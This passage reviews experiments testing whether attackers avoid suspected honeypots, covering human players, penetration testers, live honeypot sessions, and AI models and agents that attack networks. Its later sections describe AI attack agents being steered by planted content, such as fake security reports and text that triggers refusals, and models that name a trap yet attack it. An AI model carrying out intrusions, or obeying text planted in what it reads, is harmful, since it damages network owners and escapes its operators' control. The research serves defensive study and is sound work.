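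In *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether fear of losing money explains the gap between how often people attack and what the equilibrium predicts. They gave some of their 396 online players 100 points to start with, worth $1 in total. Half of the 396 could not see how often each computer was monitored. Among those who could, players given starting points attacked less in the first two rounds, but the difference had disappeared by the third, when the others had accumulated points too. Starting points made no difference among players who could not see the monitoring rates, and had no significant effect overall. Fear of losing a dollar therefore accounts for at most a small part of the gap.

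In the same experiment, people attacked more often when they could see the odds, at least if they had started with no points. Players who couldn't see the odds chose computers with large gains and small losses, which were also the ones analysts monitored most. These players received more warnings and withdrew more often.

Participants attacked slightly less often with practice. In the 2021 results, the attack rate fell slightly over the four rounds, but the decline was not statistically significant. In the experiment on losses, which had more participants, the rate fell significantly but gradually from round to round and stayed far above 33%.

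A later version of the game closed more of the gap, partly by accident. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues made the warnings unreliable, as they might be on a real network. The game omitted 30% of the warnings that the scheme called for and showed a false warning in 10% of the cases where it called for none. They adjusted the rate of bluffing so that an attack after a visible warning would still break even. Because fewer warnings appeared, a rational attacker who obeyed all of them should attack more often than before, about 53% of the time if gains and losses are equal.

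The 101 online workers in this version attacked less than the original players did. Many of them attacked about 60% of the time, and far fewer attacked almost always. Analysts sometimes caught these players on computers that had shown no warning, although the players had been told this could not happen. They responded by trusting the warnings more, while still attacking freely when they saw none. Cranford and colleagues compared them with the players from 2021, who had earned twice as much per point, so differences in pay or recruitment may account for some of the change.

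### Disguising both kinds of machine

*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation in which participants typed commands to scan machines, break in and steal a file, which is more realistic than clicking on six computers. The 48 participants had passed a quiz on computer security, and 77% had taken a course in it, but they were not professional testers. They earned $12 plus a bonus of up to $10.

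The network had 40 machines, half of them honeypots, though participants did not know the proportion. Participants gained 30 points for breaking into a production system, or 100 in total if they also stole its file. They lost the same amounts if the machine was a honeypot. G and L are again equal, so h is at the threshold if a machine's appearance gives no clue to whether it is a honeypot. Aggarwal and colleagues did not calculate an equilibrium attack rate, and a one-hour time limit kept participants from attacking every machine. The median participant broke into 12 or 13 machines.

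The experiment is more useful as a test of how attackers respond to appearances. In the default group, every machine looked like what it was. In the second group, honeypots looked like production systems, so all machines looked alike. In the third group, honeypots looked like production systems and production systems looked like honeypots.

A rational attacker who knew the defender's policy would attack no honeypots in either the default group or the swapped group, where looking like a honeypot indicates that a system is real. Participants had to discover the swap from their scores, and there is no sign that they did. Honeypots drew a larger share of attack attempts in both disguised groups than in the default group, and the two disguised groups did not differ significantly.

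Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that either form of disguise is better than none, but their design offers another explanation. An attempt to break in always succeeded on an undisguised honeypot and succeeded 40% of the time on a disguised one. On production systems, the rates were 40% without a disguise and 80% with one. Suppose that participants chose machines completely at random and kept trying until they got in. The share of attempts on honeypots would then be:

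| Group | Tries per honeypot | Tries per production system | Share of attempts on honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Honeypots disguised | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Both disguised | 2.5 | 1.25 | 67% |

Random choice would produce the same order that the experiment found, even if no one was deceived. It would also make the share of successful break-ins that were on honeypots the same in every group, and the experiment found no significant difference in that share. Participants in the disguised groups stole more files from honeypots, but that result falls just short of the usual standard of significance. They also scored fewer points than the default group, but that difference was not significant either.

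Participants also had a command that estimated how likely a machine was to be a decoy. It took ten seconds of their hour, and the instructions gave its reliability as only 50%. If that means it was right half the time, it flagged real machines at the same rate as decoys and was useless, but more than half the participants said it had influenced which machines they attacked.

Participants got faster with practice but not noticeably more careful. They spent longer on their first two break-ins than on later ones, and Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that some may have started attacking quickly and at random after a few attempts.

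### Capturing flags in a honeypot

Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, recruited 18 people who already knew how to find and exploit software flaws, and paid each $50 regardless of how well they did. Participants did a capture-the-flag exercise, a common security competition in which contestants break into a program to read a hidden piece of text. Each participant faced up to three vulnerable programs, in order of difficulty.

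Each program had no protection, a filter for known attack code, or a "honey-patch". This is a repair that closes the flaw but pretends that it is still open, and moves the intruder into a honeypot containing a false flag. These are the numbers of participants who captured a flag, real or false:

| Program | No protection (real flag) | Filter (real flag) | Honey-patch (false flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
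| Easiest | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Middle | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| Hardest | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Nobody captured a real flag from a honey-patched program during the exercise, and nobody who captured a false one realised it.

Bhambri and colleagues compared these results with a game in which the attacker moves from program to program and the defender chooses which one to honey-patch. They looked for a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a random mix of defences without knowing exactly what kind of attacker it faces. To solve the game, they needed the probability that an attack succeeds at each stage. Chauhan (2022), in a master's thesis on the project, notes that earlier models relied on figures created by experts.

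The experts got an important figure wrong. They gave an attacker a 40% chance of capturing the real flag despite a honeypot, but the estimate from the exercise was zero. Using the figures from the exercise hardly changed the recommended defence, however. If the defender gives future stages almost full weight, the probability of protecting the easiest program rises from 0.46 to 0.50. The defender's expected payoff at the start of the game fell slightly, so the experts had been a little too optimistic about the defence as a whole. The figures from the exercise are also doubtful. They include a 40% chance of a successful attack on the hardest program when it has no honeypot, but participants succeeded in 6 of 10 such attempts.

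The comparison is between two estimates of the defender's payoff, so it does not show how often attackers should hold back. Participants had no reason to hold back, because there was no penalty for a false flag and they were told to attack each program in turn. They also could not learn from a trap, since nobody told them about it until the exercise was over. One participant then went back to the middle program, knowing that its flag had been false, and escaped from the honeypot.

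## Do attackers who suspect a trap stay away?

Unlike Bhambri and colleagues, some researchers warn skilled human or artificial attackers that a network may contain decoys, then record what the attackers do.

In the basic game, a warning deters an attacker only if it raises h above the threshold prior. If an attacker continues after a warning, their belief may still be below the threshold, which is consistent with the model. But if they continue despite believing that the machine is probably a honeypot, that counts against the model.

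Besides withdrawing or attacking regardless, real attackers can slow down, by checking machines more carefully or taking a longer route to their target. The basic game leaves out this option because it treats an attack as a single act with fixed payoffs. Carroll and Grosu's version comes closer, because the attacker can accept a lower payoff to test a machine.

### A day on a network with decoys

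In the Tularosa study, the largest experiment of this kind, 139 professional penetration testers (people whom organisations pay to attack their networks) each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results of 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

Each participant worked alone on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. About half of the participants also had 50 decoys on their network, so h was 0.5 for them. The decoys were of the low-interaction type. They answered scans almost exactly as the real machines did, but every attack on them failed. The researchers also told about half of the participants, some with decoys and some without, that "There may be deception on the network." (One sentence in the paper assigns this warning to everyone who had decoys,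 but the rest of the design contradicts it.)

Participants had to act as a well-organised group that already had a foothold in the company, and find out as much as possible about valuable targets without spoiling later operations. The researchers set no fixed goal, such as a flag to capture, because it would have changed the behaviour they wanted to observe. The study therefore measures progress in several ways. EternalBlue, in the table below, is a well-known attack on Windows that would have worked on several of the real machines.

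| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys hindered participants whether or not they had been warned. Participants with decoys reported far fewer successes and sent 25% less data to the real machines than those without. Six of the 60 with decoys took valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 without, though that difference falls just short of statistical significance. Every participant with decoys set off an alarm on one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

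Much of this effect does not require attackers to suspect a trap. The decoys doubled the number of machines to examine, and attacks on the decoys could not succeed. Participants who faced decoys without being warned about them often kept repeating failed attacks. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages from the EternalBlue exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants blamed themselves or their tools, as people had in an earlier pilot study.

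The share of effort that went into decoys is less certain. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count 710 commands that contained a decoy's address and report this as 52% of all commands that contained a machine's address. Half the machines were decoys, so that figure would mean participants did not avoid them at all. But the paper also reports that these 60 participants targeted an average of 22.8 real machines each, or about 1,367 in total, and 710 is 52% of 1,367. The 52% may therefore compare commands aimed at decoys with those aimed at real machines, not with the total, in which case the decoys' share was closer to a third.

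### What the warning changed

The warning's effect is clearest among the 60 participants who had decoys. Metasploit, in the second row, is a widely used program for launching attacks.

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until first contact with a decoy | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoys chosen as Metasploit targets, average | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Alerts for any contact with a decoy, average | 12,677 | 17,903 |
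| Alerts for concentrated probing of one decoy, average | 892 | 711 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

People who had heard the warning reached a decoy sooner and touched decoys more often, but only half as many tried to log in to one. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning led them to look for the deception, and one participant complained of wasting a lot of time that way. In the pilot study, people who were told specifically to expect decoys started more slowly, perhaps because a precise warning makes people cautious, while a vague one makes them search.

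In terms of Carroll and Grosu's game, the warning seems to have moved people from attacking towards testing. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues instead take the drop in logins as a sign that the warned participants made less progress. They see no evidence that these participants, who kept setting off alarms all day, were avoiding decoys. Either way, the participants slowed down. Those who had heard the warning, whether or not decoys were present, also took an average of 175 minutes to choose their first real target in Metasploit, compared with 129 for the others, though this difference is not quite statistically significant.

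Attacks on real machines also fell. The group with both decoys and a warning made the fewest detected EternalBlue attacks, 0.9 on average. An attacker who cannot tell real machines from decoys has to hold back from both. These professionals attacked less, but the basic game predicts that they would stop completely.

They were poor at telling the machines apart. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person, who had heard the warning, also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant wrote. Reeves and Ashenden (2025), in *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’*, quote a similar finding from Ferguson-Walter's doctoral thesis on deception. Once attackers knew about the deception, they took anything unusual as confirmation that a machine was fake, even when it was real.

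On a network without decoys, the warning alone had no statistically significant effect. The average number of reported successes fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but individual results varied too much for the drop to be strong evidence of an effect, and the number of detected EternalBlue attacks hardly changed. Some participants still blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy, without the mistakes and odd settings that attackers on a real network could take for traps.

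The individual results should be treated with some caution, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference. Several of the results they do report are only just significant. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result. The study also provides little evidence on whether attackers who suspect a trap leave a network, because participants were under contract to spend the day on the task and touching a decoy lost them only time. They could give up on a machine, and those who were warned seem to have done so sooner, but they could not move to another company's network.

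### Planning a route around decoys

Reeves and Ashenden's own study had only ten participants, all professionals with experience in offensive security, but it recorded their reasoning. A week beforehand, they received a map of a simulated company network with 972 nodes, such as user accounts, computers and groups that share permissions. Starting from ten nodes they already controlled, they had to plan a route to the group of accounts that controls the whole network.

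Participants first explained their routes aloud. The researchers then told them that certain nodes were decoys that would alert the company's security staff, and asked them to plan again. They were free to keep the same route. The map contained no decoys, so any change came from the warning or from being asked a second time.

Four of the ten could not give a specific route after the warning. For the other six, the average length rose from 6.7 nodes to 7.7, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.109). The test statistic Reeves and Ashenden report matches three routes getting longer and three staying the same length. No comparison group planned twice without a warning. People probably offer their shortest route first, so a second attempt would tend to be longer anyway.

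Four participants did not name a safe second route when interviewed, but this does not show that they would leave a network. Reeves and Ashenden go too far in describing them as attackers who would look for softer targets, although one participant did mention giving up and finding one. Elsewhere, Reeves and Ashenden suggest that the four may have been unable to decide, which seems at least as likely.

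The participants' comments show how a warning can change the meaning of the same clue. One participant was pleased to find an administrator's account within reach, but after the warning thought it looked too tempting and considered avoiding it. A real weakness had become a deterrent, much as in Rowe's fake honeypots, without the defender changing anything. Others expected attackers to carry on. One said that many would assume there were no decoys, and another that security staff might dismiss the alarm as false. A third comment was that an attacker set on one particular organisation would just have to be slower and more methodical.

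Reeves and Ashenden also tested how many decoys it would take to catch these routes. They placed the decoys with an algorithm by Ngo and others, which solves a Stackelberg game in which the attacker takes only shortest routes and cannot recognise a decoy. Six decoys, or 0.6% of the nodes, were enough to catch all the routes from before and after the warning. With five or fewer, the decoys caught a smaller share of the later routes than of the earlier ones. Defenders with very few decoys may therefore catch fewer attackers if they announce them, but twelve routes from six people on one map are too little evidence to be sure.

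Reeves and Ashenden still see promise in publicizing decoys. Intruders often read a company's job advertisements and press releases, so a company could mention decoys there whether or not it had installed any. This would apply Rowe's idea of spreading stories about fake honeypots to the company's own announcements.

### AI models that name the trap and attack it

Language models can now carry out attacks, so researchers can repeat such tests far more often than they could with professionals. One of these tests uses Honeyquest, a questionnaire that Kahlhofer and others developed for people. Respondents see file listings, web server logs and similar records, and say which lines look worth attacking and which look like traps.

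For *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 174 of these questions to 21 AI models and compared the answers with those of 47 people from the original study. The three researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells security products, and they advise defenders to plant much more bait.

| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Traps marked for attack | 78.5% | 37% |
| Real weaknesses correctly identified | 77.6% | 44% |

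Every model marked traps more often than the people did on average, at rates from 61% to 92%. Prinos and colleagues emphasise this result, shown in the first row, but the second row explains much of it, because the models marked more of everything and marked traps about as often as real weaknesses. The people marked traps slightly less often than real weaknesses, so they showed only a slight ability to tell the two apart.

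When a language model's written reasoning mentioned a trap, the model still attacked 73% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Across the 21 models, how often a model mentioned traps was almost unrelated to how often it attacked them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of cases and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% of cases and attacked 68%.

One of the white paper's examples suggests that the 73% may be too high. The model Kimi K2.5 correctly names two lines as decoys, then attacks a third, a trap that it mistakes for a valuable server. If Prinos and colleagues counted such cases, the 73% includes attacks on traps that the model had not flagged. Suspicion also seems to have deterred some attacks, since the models attacked 73% of the time when they voiced it and 78.5% of the time overall.

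The models probably faced no penalty for marking a trap. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. There was no further work for an alarm to interrupt. When L is zero, attacking is the best choice in the basic game at any h below 1, so a model that wrote "this is probably a honeypot" and attacked would not contradict the game's prediction. But the people were also only answering a questionnaire, so the lack of a penalty does not explain why they marked so much less than the models did. They may have answered as they would on a real network, where getting caught matters.

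When a trap appeared near a real weakness, people were 22% less likely to target the real one, but the models showed no such drop. The format also affects this finding. In the honeypot selection game, a decoy protects its neighbours because the attacker can attack only one machine, but a model that can mark every line in one answer can target both the trap and the real weakness.

### Agents that are free to leave

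In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can run commands and receive the results. Each agent attacked web applications with a definite goal, such as changing an administrator's password. The researchers told each agent that it might be facing a honeypot, and that it could report one and leave.

The honeypots imitated 16 applications. In some, a language model wrote the replies, while others followed simple rules. The agents recognised the rule-based honeypots at a very high rate but reported only about 24% of those that used a language model. They sent an average of 31 requests to a rule-based honeypot and 79 to one that used a language model. The agents seem to have withdrawn once they were confident enough that they faced a trap, but part of the difference may arise because rule-based honeypots offer less to explore and the agents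 had instructions to give up if they could not reach their goal.

Attackers that recognised a honeypot did not always leave quickly. When Vero and colleagues told the language models to convince attackers that the application was secure, the attacking agents reported 45% of the honeypots, almost twice as many as before, but they also sent more requests, 102 on average. A defender can still learn a good deal from an attacker that recognises the honeypot late.

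Agents also sometimes called a real application a honeypot. Gemini CLI did so about as often as it correctly reported a language-model honeypot, so its reports carried little information.

Vero and colleagues then tested whether the warning made the agents less successful on real applications with a known weakness. Each figure is the share of 80 attempts that succeeded. The first two agents are simple programs built around the named models, and the other two are commercial coding tools.

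| Agent | No mention of honeypots | Warned and free to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 69% |
| Claude Code | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini CLI | 91% | 89% |

The warning did not deter these agents from attacking real targets. This is consistent with the basic game if their estimate of h stayed below the threshold. The instructions gave no odds, so the agents had no particular reason to estimate h as high.

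### Warnings that stopped AI agents

The security company Tracebit got a different result from a similar warning. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) describes a benchmark of ten AI models and 951 attacks on a cloud environment containing canaries, which are decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when used. According to *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), agents warned that they might face deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes, such as full control of the account. Neither summary gives the rates with and without the warning. Tracebit has an interest in the answer because it sells canaries and calls offensive AI agents an "existential threat" to a company like it.

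hrbrmstr describes this benchmark as a replication of the Tularosa study and notes that it conflicts with the Honeyquest results, where even models that noticed a trap usually attacked. The tests differ in ways that could matter. An agent in a cloud account has several routes to its goal and can abandon the suspicious ones, which may also mean abandoning the routes that work. In Honeyval, each agent had one application to attack, and a model answering Honeyquest had nothing to lose by marking every line. An experiment that gave the same agents the same warning in all three settings would show whether this explanation is right.

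Cox also objects that, in practice, defenders do not write the instructions that attackers give their agents. But defenders do control what an agent reads once it is inside their systems. In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* reported tests of a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 attacks without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

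Attacks can stop for reasons other than deterrence. Cox describes planted text that triggers a model's safety training, making the model refuse to continue. Such text cut the share of attacks that gained full administrator rights from 57% to 5%, but a refusal does not depend on weighing G against L. The October tests excluded refusals, so refusals do not explain the effect of the fake report.

Other decoys in the October tests mainly slowed the attackers. One model, GLM, took an average of 31 minutes instead of 4 to reach its first objective when it had to break through layers of planted encryption, but it reached one in all ten attacks. With nine kinds of trap in place at once, a model called Astra worked for 81 minutes instead of 9 and still reached an objective in 8 of 10 attacks. These agents lost time because they treated decoys as real, while the professionals in the Tularosa study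 lost some of theirs because they suspected that real machines were decoys.

The fake report is the clearest case of suspicion ending an attack, but it supports only part of the basic game. Agents that believed a target was a honeypot left it alone, as the threshold predicts. But a rational attacker would not have believed the report so readily, because a defender can label a real system as a decoy with almost no effort. AI agents may become more sceptical too, since Tracebit expects its findings to reach the training data of future models and already finds more capable models harder to deceive.

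## What do recorded sessions on real honeypots show?

The people and AI agents in those tests were doing tasks researchers had assigned, whereas intruders on the open internet choose their own targets and do not know that anyone is studying them. A honeypot records each visit as a session, which shows what the intruder did between entering and leaving the system. Most of the sessions described here took place over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux machine and run commands. Researchers have collected hundreds of millions of sessions but have rarely compared them with the predictions of game-theoretic models.

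### A honeypot that insults intruders

Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021), in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, solved a honeypot game and then ran its solution on a live machine. Their game has the same two types of machine as the basic game. The attacker believes that h is 0.1 and can attack or resign. The defender can allow a command, block it or, on a honeypot only, insult the attacker. The attacker doesn't know that production systems never insult users, so an insult doesn't prove to the attacker that the machine is a honeypot.

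Their payoffs differ from those of the basic game. An attacker on a production system gains information or access, and the satisfaction of winning. On a honeypot, the attacker can enjoy exploring a strange system or competing with its owner, and may gain prestige among other hackers. Schneider and colleagues assign whole numbers to these gains and to the cost of attacking, and these numbers make attacking better than resigning on either kind of machine. L is therefore negative, so the attacker should attack at any h, and the 10% figure does not affect the predicted attack rate.

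In equilibrium, the attacker always attacks and a production system blocks every command. A honeypot allows the command, blocks it or insults the attacker, each a third of the time.

In late 2018, Schneider and colleagues put three honeypots online. All three ran Cowrie, a free program that imitates a Linux machine, and differed only in how they answered commands. Gamepot followed the equilibrium. Heliza copied the mixture of responses that an earlier honeypot of that name had learned from experience. The third, a control, allowed every command Cowrie can imitate. To attract people rather than automated programs, the researchers chose strong passwords and leaked them on websites where hackers look for stolen data.

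| | Control | Heliza | Gamepot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 149 | 67 | 14 |
| Median length in seconds | 235 | 170 | 119 |
| Sessions with at most one command | 50 (34%) | 15 (22%) | 1 (7%) |
| Sessions with more than 200 commands | 3 (2%) | 11 (16%) | 2 (14%) |

Most intruders ignored a block or an insult and repeated the command. A few pressed the return key several times, and some replied with insults of their own. The honeypot's insults came from an optional setting of a standard Linux command, so an intruder could have met them on a real machine. One intruder, who made enough typing errors to seem human, probably accounts for nine sessions on Heliza. This person tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency, take over the administrator's account, and then delete the whole system. When all of this failed, they seem to have blamed the network settings, and in one session they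 tried to set up a firewall against other intruders.

Schneider and colleagues saw no session in which a block or an insult made an intruder reveal anything new, though both wasted intruders' time. Repeated commands probably explain why very long lists of commands were more common on the two honeypots that blocked and insulted.

Their model predicts that every attacker attacks, but they point out that 66 of the 230 sessions contained at most one command. They suggest that real attackers may think honeypots are more common than the model assumes, though they wonder why such an attacker would log in at all. Believing that honeypots are more common would not resolve the conflict, because only different payoffs could make these intruders resign. They also suggest that some visitors were merely curious whether the leaked passwords worked.

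Whether there is a conflict depends on what counts as an attack. Logging in with a stolen password is already a break-in, and by that standard all 230 intruders attacked. But that result was guaranteed, because anyone who gave up before logging in left no session.

Schneider and colleagues had also expected the two honeypots that blocked and insulted to hold intruders longer than the control, but neither did. Gamepot went online eleven weeks after the others and has only 14 sessions, which they consider too few for statistics. Cowrie also ends sessions at around 900 seconds, and at least a quarter of those on Heliza and the control came close to that limit. The equilibrium also gives little reason to expect a difference. It mixes the three responses, which is optimal only if they are equally good for the honeypot, so a honeypot that allowed everything should have gained as much from these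 attackers as Gamepot did. Each response probably has a one-third chance only because of how the software that solved the game handles ties.

The sessions therefore neither confirm nor refute the equilibrium. They could not have tested the attacker's belief, because nothing in this game depends on it.

### Blocking intruders and watching them return

The original Heliza came from a group that had already used game theory to decide when a honeypot should obstruct intruders. Wagener, State and colleagues (2009), in *Self Adaptive High Interaction Honeypots Driven by Game Theory*, had manually interfered with intruders' tools and noticed that some intruders came back to fix the problem. A honeypot that makes programs fail at the right moments might therefore reveal more tools and more of the places where intruders store them.

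In the game designed by Wagener and colleagues, the honeypot chooses how often to block the programs an intruder tries to run. After a block, the intruder can retry, look for another way or quit. To find the payoffs, they ran a high-interaction honeypot for seven weeks in early 2009 and recorded 637 logins. From these they estimated how likely each of 91 programs was to follow another, and then simulated intruders facing different blocking rates.

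The game was solved in two versions. In the first, every extra step an intruder takes helps the honeypot and hurts the intruder. In the solution, the honeypot blocks about 67% of programs on average, and the intruder quits after about 77% of blocks. In the second, the payoffs depend on how far the blocks push the intruder off the most common route. The honeypot then blocks 47% of programs on average, and the intruder quits after 33% of blocks.

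The predicted quitting rates could be tested on a live honeypot, but Wagener and colleagues did not run one that blocked programs. They used the 637 recorded logins to supply numbers for the simulation, not to test its result. Trying every combination of strategies on real intruders would have required 2,684 different honeypot set-ups. The game also leaves out h. Wagener and colleagues say that some intruders quit because they suspect a trap and others because the machine seems worthless, but the model treats both as the same action.

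Medková, Husák and Drašar (2017), in *Network Defence Strategy Evaluation*, tested a game-theoretic defence against live attackers. At Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, they set up five honeypots with weak passwords and names such as "mail" and "db", and treated them as production systems to defend. Attackers tried to guess the passwords. One defence used the equilibrium of a game to decide each minute whether to block an attacker, and the other chose the action with the lowest immediate penalty. The researchers scored each attack by adding up penalties for stolen services, time during which a service was blocked, and changes to the firewall. They then ran the same defences on 15,214 attacks recorded in earlier years, so these attackers could not react to the defences.

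| Average penalty per attack | Recorded attacks | Live attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theory defence | 1,006 | 803 |
| Cost-based defence | 1,110 | 489 |

The game-theory defence did slightly better than the other defence in the simulation but much worse on the live network. Its main weakness was that it planned only five minutes ahead, because longer games took too much computing. Its blocks were therefore short, while an average attack lasted about 26 minutes. When a block ended, the attacker carried on, and the defence had to change the firewall again. Attackers guessed a password in 27% of attacks against the game-theory defence and in 14% against the other.

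Medková and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulation and the live network to attackers reacting to the defence. That is plausible but not certain, because the attackers were also different. The recorded attacks ran from 2011 to mid-2016, while each live defence ran for a separate two weeks in August 2016.

The clearest sign that attackers reacted to an active defence is that more of them came back. About 25% did so within ten days, compared with 11% in the earlier records. Medková and colleagues suggest that attackers may have concluded that a defended machine must be valuable, or may have been running programs that automatically finish a list of passwords. The second explanation seems more likely, since returning attackers rarely repeated passwords they had already tried.

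The first would be an example of the belief updating that honeypot games describe. In Schneider's equilibrium, for example, production systems block every command and honeypots block only a third, so one blocked command lowers the attacker's belief that the machine is a honeypot from 10% to about 4%. The Masaryk game does not model this belief. Its attackers lose nothing by attacking and gain nothing by leaving, so they never have a reason to leave. The recorded attackers' persistence fits the game, but it isn't evidence of whether they suspected a honeypot.

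### Do realistic files keep intruders interested?

Barron and Nikiforakis (2017), in *Picky Attackers*, varied what intruders found on 102 honeypots over four months. Their results bear on the claim that attackers ignore how a machine looks, though they did not start from a game-theoretic model. Some honeypots were plain copies of Cowrie with no user files. Others had randomly generated files, and a third group had carefully arranged folders of documents, music and pictures, like those on a computer that someone uses.

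They also changed how hard it was to get in:

| Round | How intruders got in | Logins | Sessions by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any password worked within three tries | 210,848 | 434 |
| 2 | intruders had to guess a fairly common password | 1,383 | 40 |
| 3 | the researchers leaked the passwords | 93 | 42 |

Barron and Nikiforakis identified humans by their slow, irregular typing, with corrections. Humans made 0.2% of logins in the first round and 45% in the third.

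Automated programs rarely looked into users' folders; 59 of the 61 sessions that did were human. Humans did so on 14% of the carefully arranged honeypots they entered, 9% of the random ones and 11% of the plain ones, where there was nothing to see. Those who looked typed more commands on the carefully arranged honeypots than on the others. The percentages imply only about 30, 15 and 14 sessions, so the evidence is modest.

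The extra commands are also hard to interpret. Realistic files may have convinced intruders that the machine was real, or may simply have given them more to read. Either way, the intruders saw the files only after they had broken in. The basic game predicts whether someone attacks, not how long they stay, so this experiment doesn't test its claim about appearances.

The second round suggests that the decision is often split between a program and a person. In 39 of the 40 human sessions, the attacker seemed to know the password already. Attackers went on to type commands from only 5% of the addresses where they had to guess the password, compared with 90% of those where they seemed to know it. Barron and Nikiforakis infer that programs break in and pass the passwords on, and that people inspect the machines later from somewhere else. A researcher who counted each login as one attacker's decision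 would therefore mix automated logins, which involve no judgment about whether the machine is a honeypot, with logins by people who might make one.

Intruders in the second round also gave up quickly. Only about 6% kept guessing long enough to get in, although the passwords were common. This supports Rowe's assumption that most intruders see little difference between machines and move on when the first takes too much work.

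### Honeypots that give themselves away

If intruders avoid machines that look like traps, attacks should fall as the signs of a trap become more obvious. Rowe and colleagues tested this to support their proposal for fake honeypots. They ran two honeypots on the live internet for 46 weeks, did not try to hide the monitoring software, and gradually added more clues. A program that recognises known attack patterns counted the incidents each week.

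Attacks became fewer and less varied, as Rowe and colleagues' model predicts for attackers who grow more suspicious. The steepest fall came in the first six weeks, while the researchers were making the honeypots more obvious. But they did not run a second, less obvious pair for comparison. They also suggest that new machines attract attention because they are new, and that most attackers may finish looking them over within a few weeks. When the researchers advertised the honeypots again in week 41, attacks rose, though by less than at the start. Offline periods also seemed to stimulate attacks, which has no obvious connection with suspicion.

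Rowe and colleagues compared the last 17 weeks with records from their school's firewall and found only a mild correlation, so the pattern did not just reflect the general level of attacks on the internet. But the firewall counted incidents differently, and its records cannot replace a proper control. The researchers call their results inconclusive. Every machine in the test was a real honeypot, so they did not learn whether the same clues would protect a production system.

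For any of this to work, intruders would have to notice the clues. In a campus test, Rowe and colleagues asked 14 students and staff to pick the genuine item from pairs of real and distorted texts or file listings. They were right 64% of the time for texts and 54% for file listings, where guessing would give 50%. The result for file listings could easily be chance, which is discouraging for defenders who hope strange listings will scare intruders off.

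Thousands of honeypots on the internet are unintentionally easy to identify. Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait*, searched for the characteristic replies of 14 kinds of free honeypot software running with default settings, and found 19,208 honeypots. The same search raised no false alarms on thousands of ordinary web and mail servers.

An attacker who uses such a search can be almost certain that a matching machine is a honeypot, so in the basic game they would leave it alone. Morishita and colleagues asked 11 operators why they made detection so easy, and four replied. The technical head of one well-known security centre said that "detection by attackers is not a big issue".

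That may be true, but these operators can't establish it from the attacks they record, because a honeypot that drives away every careful intruder still receives plenty of traffic from careless ones. Morishita and colleagues write that "Nobody knows to what extent attackers care about evading honeypots." They found a list of honeypots on a public website, which suggests that some attackers do. To find out how many, researchers would have to run honeypots with changed and unchanged settings side by side, and Morishita and colleagues know of no systematic comparison of this kind.

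They also found that attackers had stored malicious files on 21 of the honeypots, apparently to download them to other victims. A honeypot that lets strangers store files serves this purpose as well as a production system would. For these attackers, L may be close to zero or negative, and they would have no reason to check whether the machine was a honeypot.

### How many intruders check for a honeypot?

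Rowe and colleagues extended their model of an attacker's time to predict when it is worth testing whether a machine is a honeypot. If half of all machines are honeypots and a full break-in takes about half an hour, an attacker should run any perfectly accurate test that takes less than about 4.5 minutes. A program can run many tests in a second or two, so rational attackers who believed that honeypots were this common would nearly always test for them.

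*We Mapped a Live P2P Botnet from a $6 Honeypot* (klavansec, 2026) describes about 16 hours of activity on one server. Of the 151 internet addresses that connected, four ran the same script in more than 208 sessions. The script examined the hardware, looked for signs of a honeypot, and checked for rival attackers. Under 3% of the addresses therefore demonstrably checked for a honeypot, although they opened many sessions. Only seven intruders tried to do anything after their first look around. The blog's figures are not quite consistent, since it reports only 91 successful logins but more than 208 sessions in which the script ran. One server observed for less than a day is also weak evidence about the internet as a whole.

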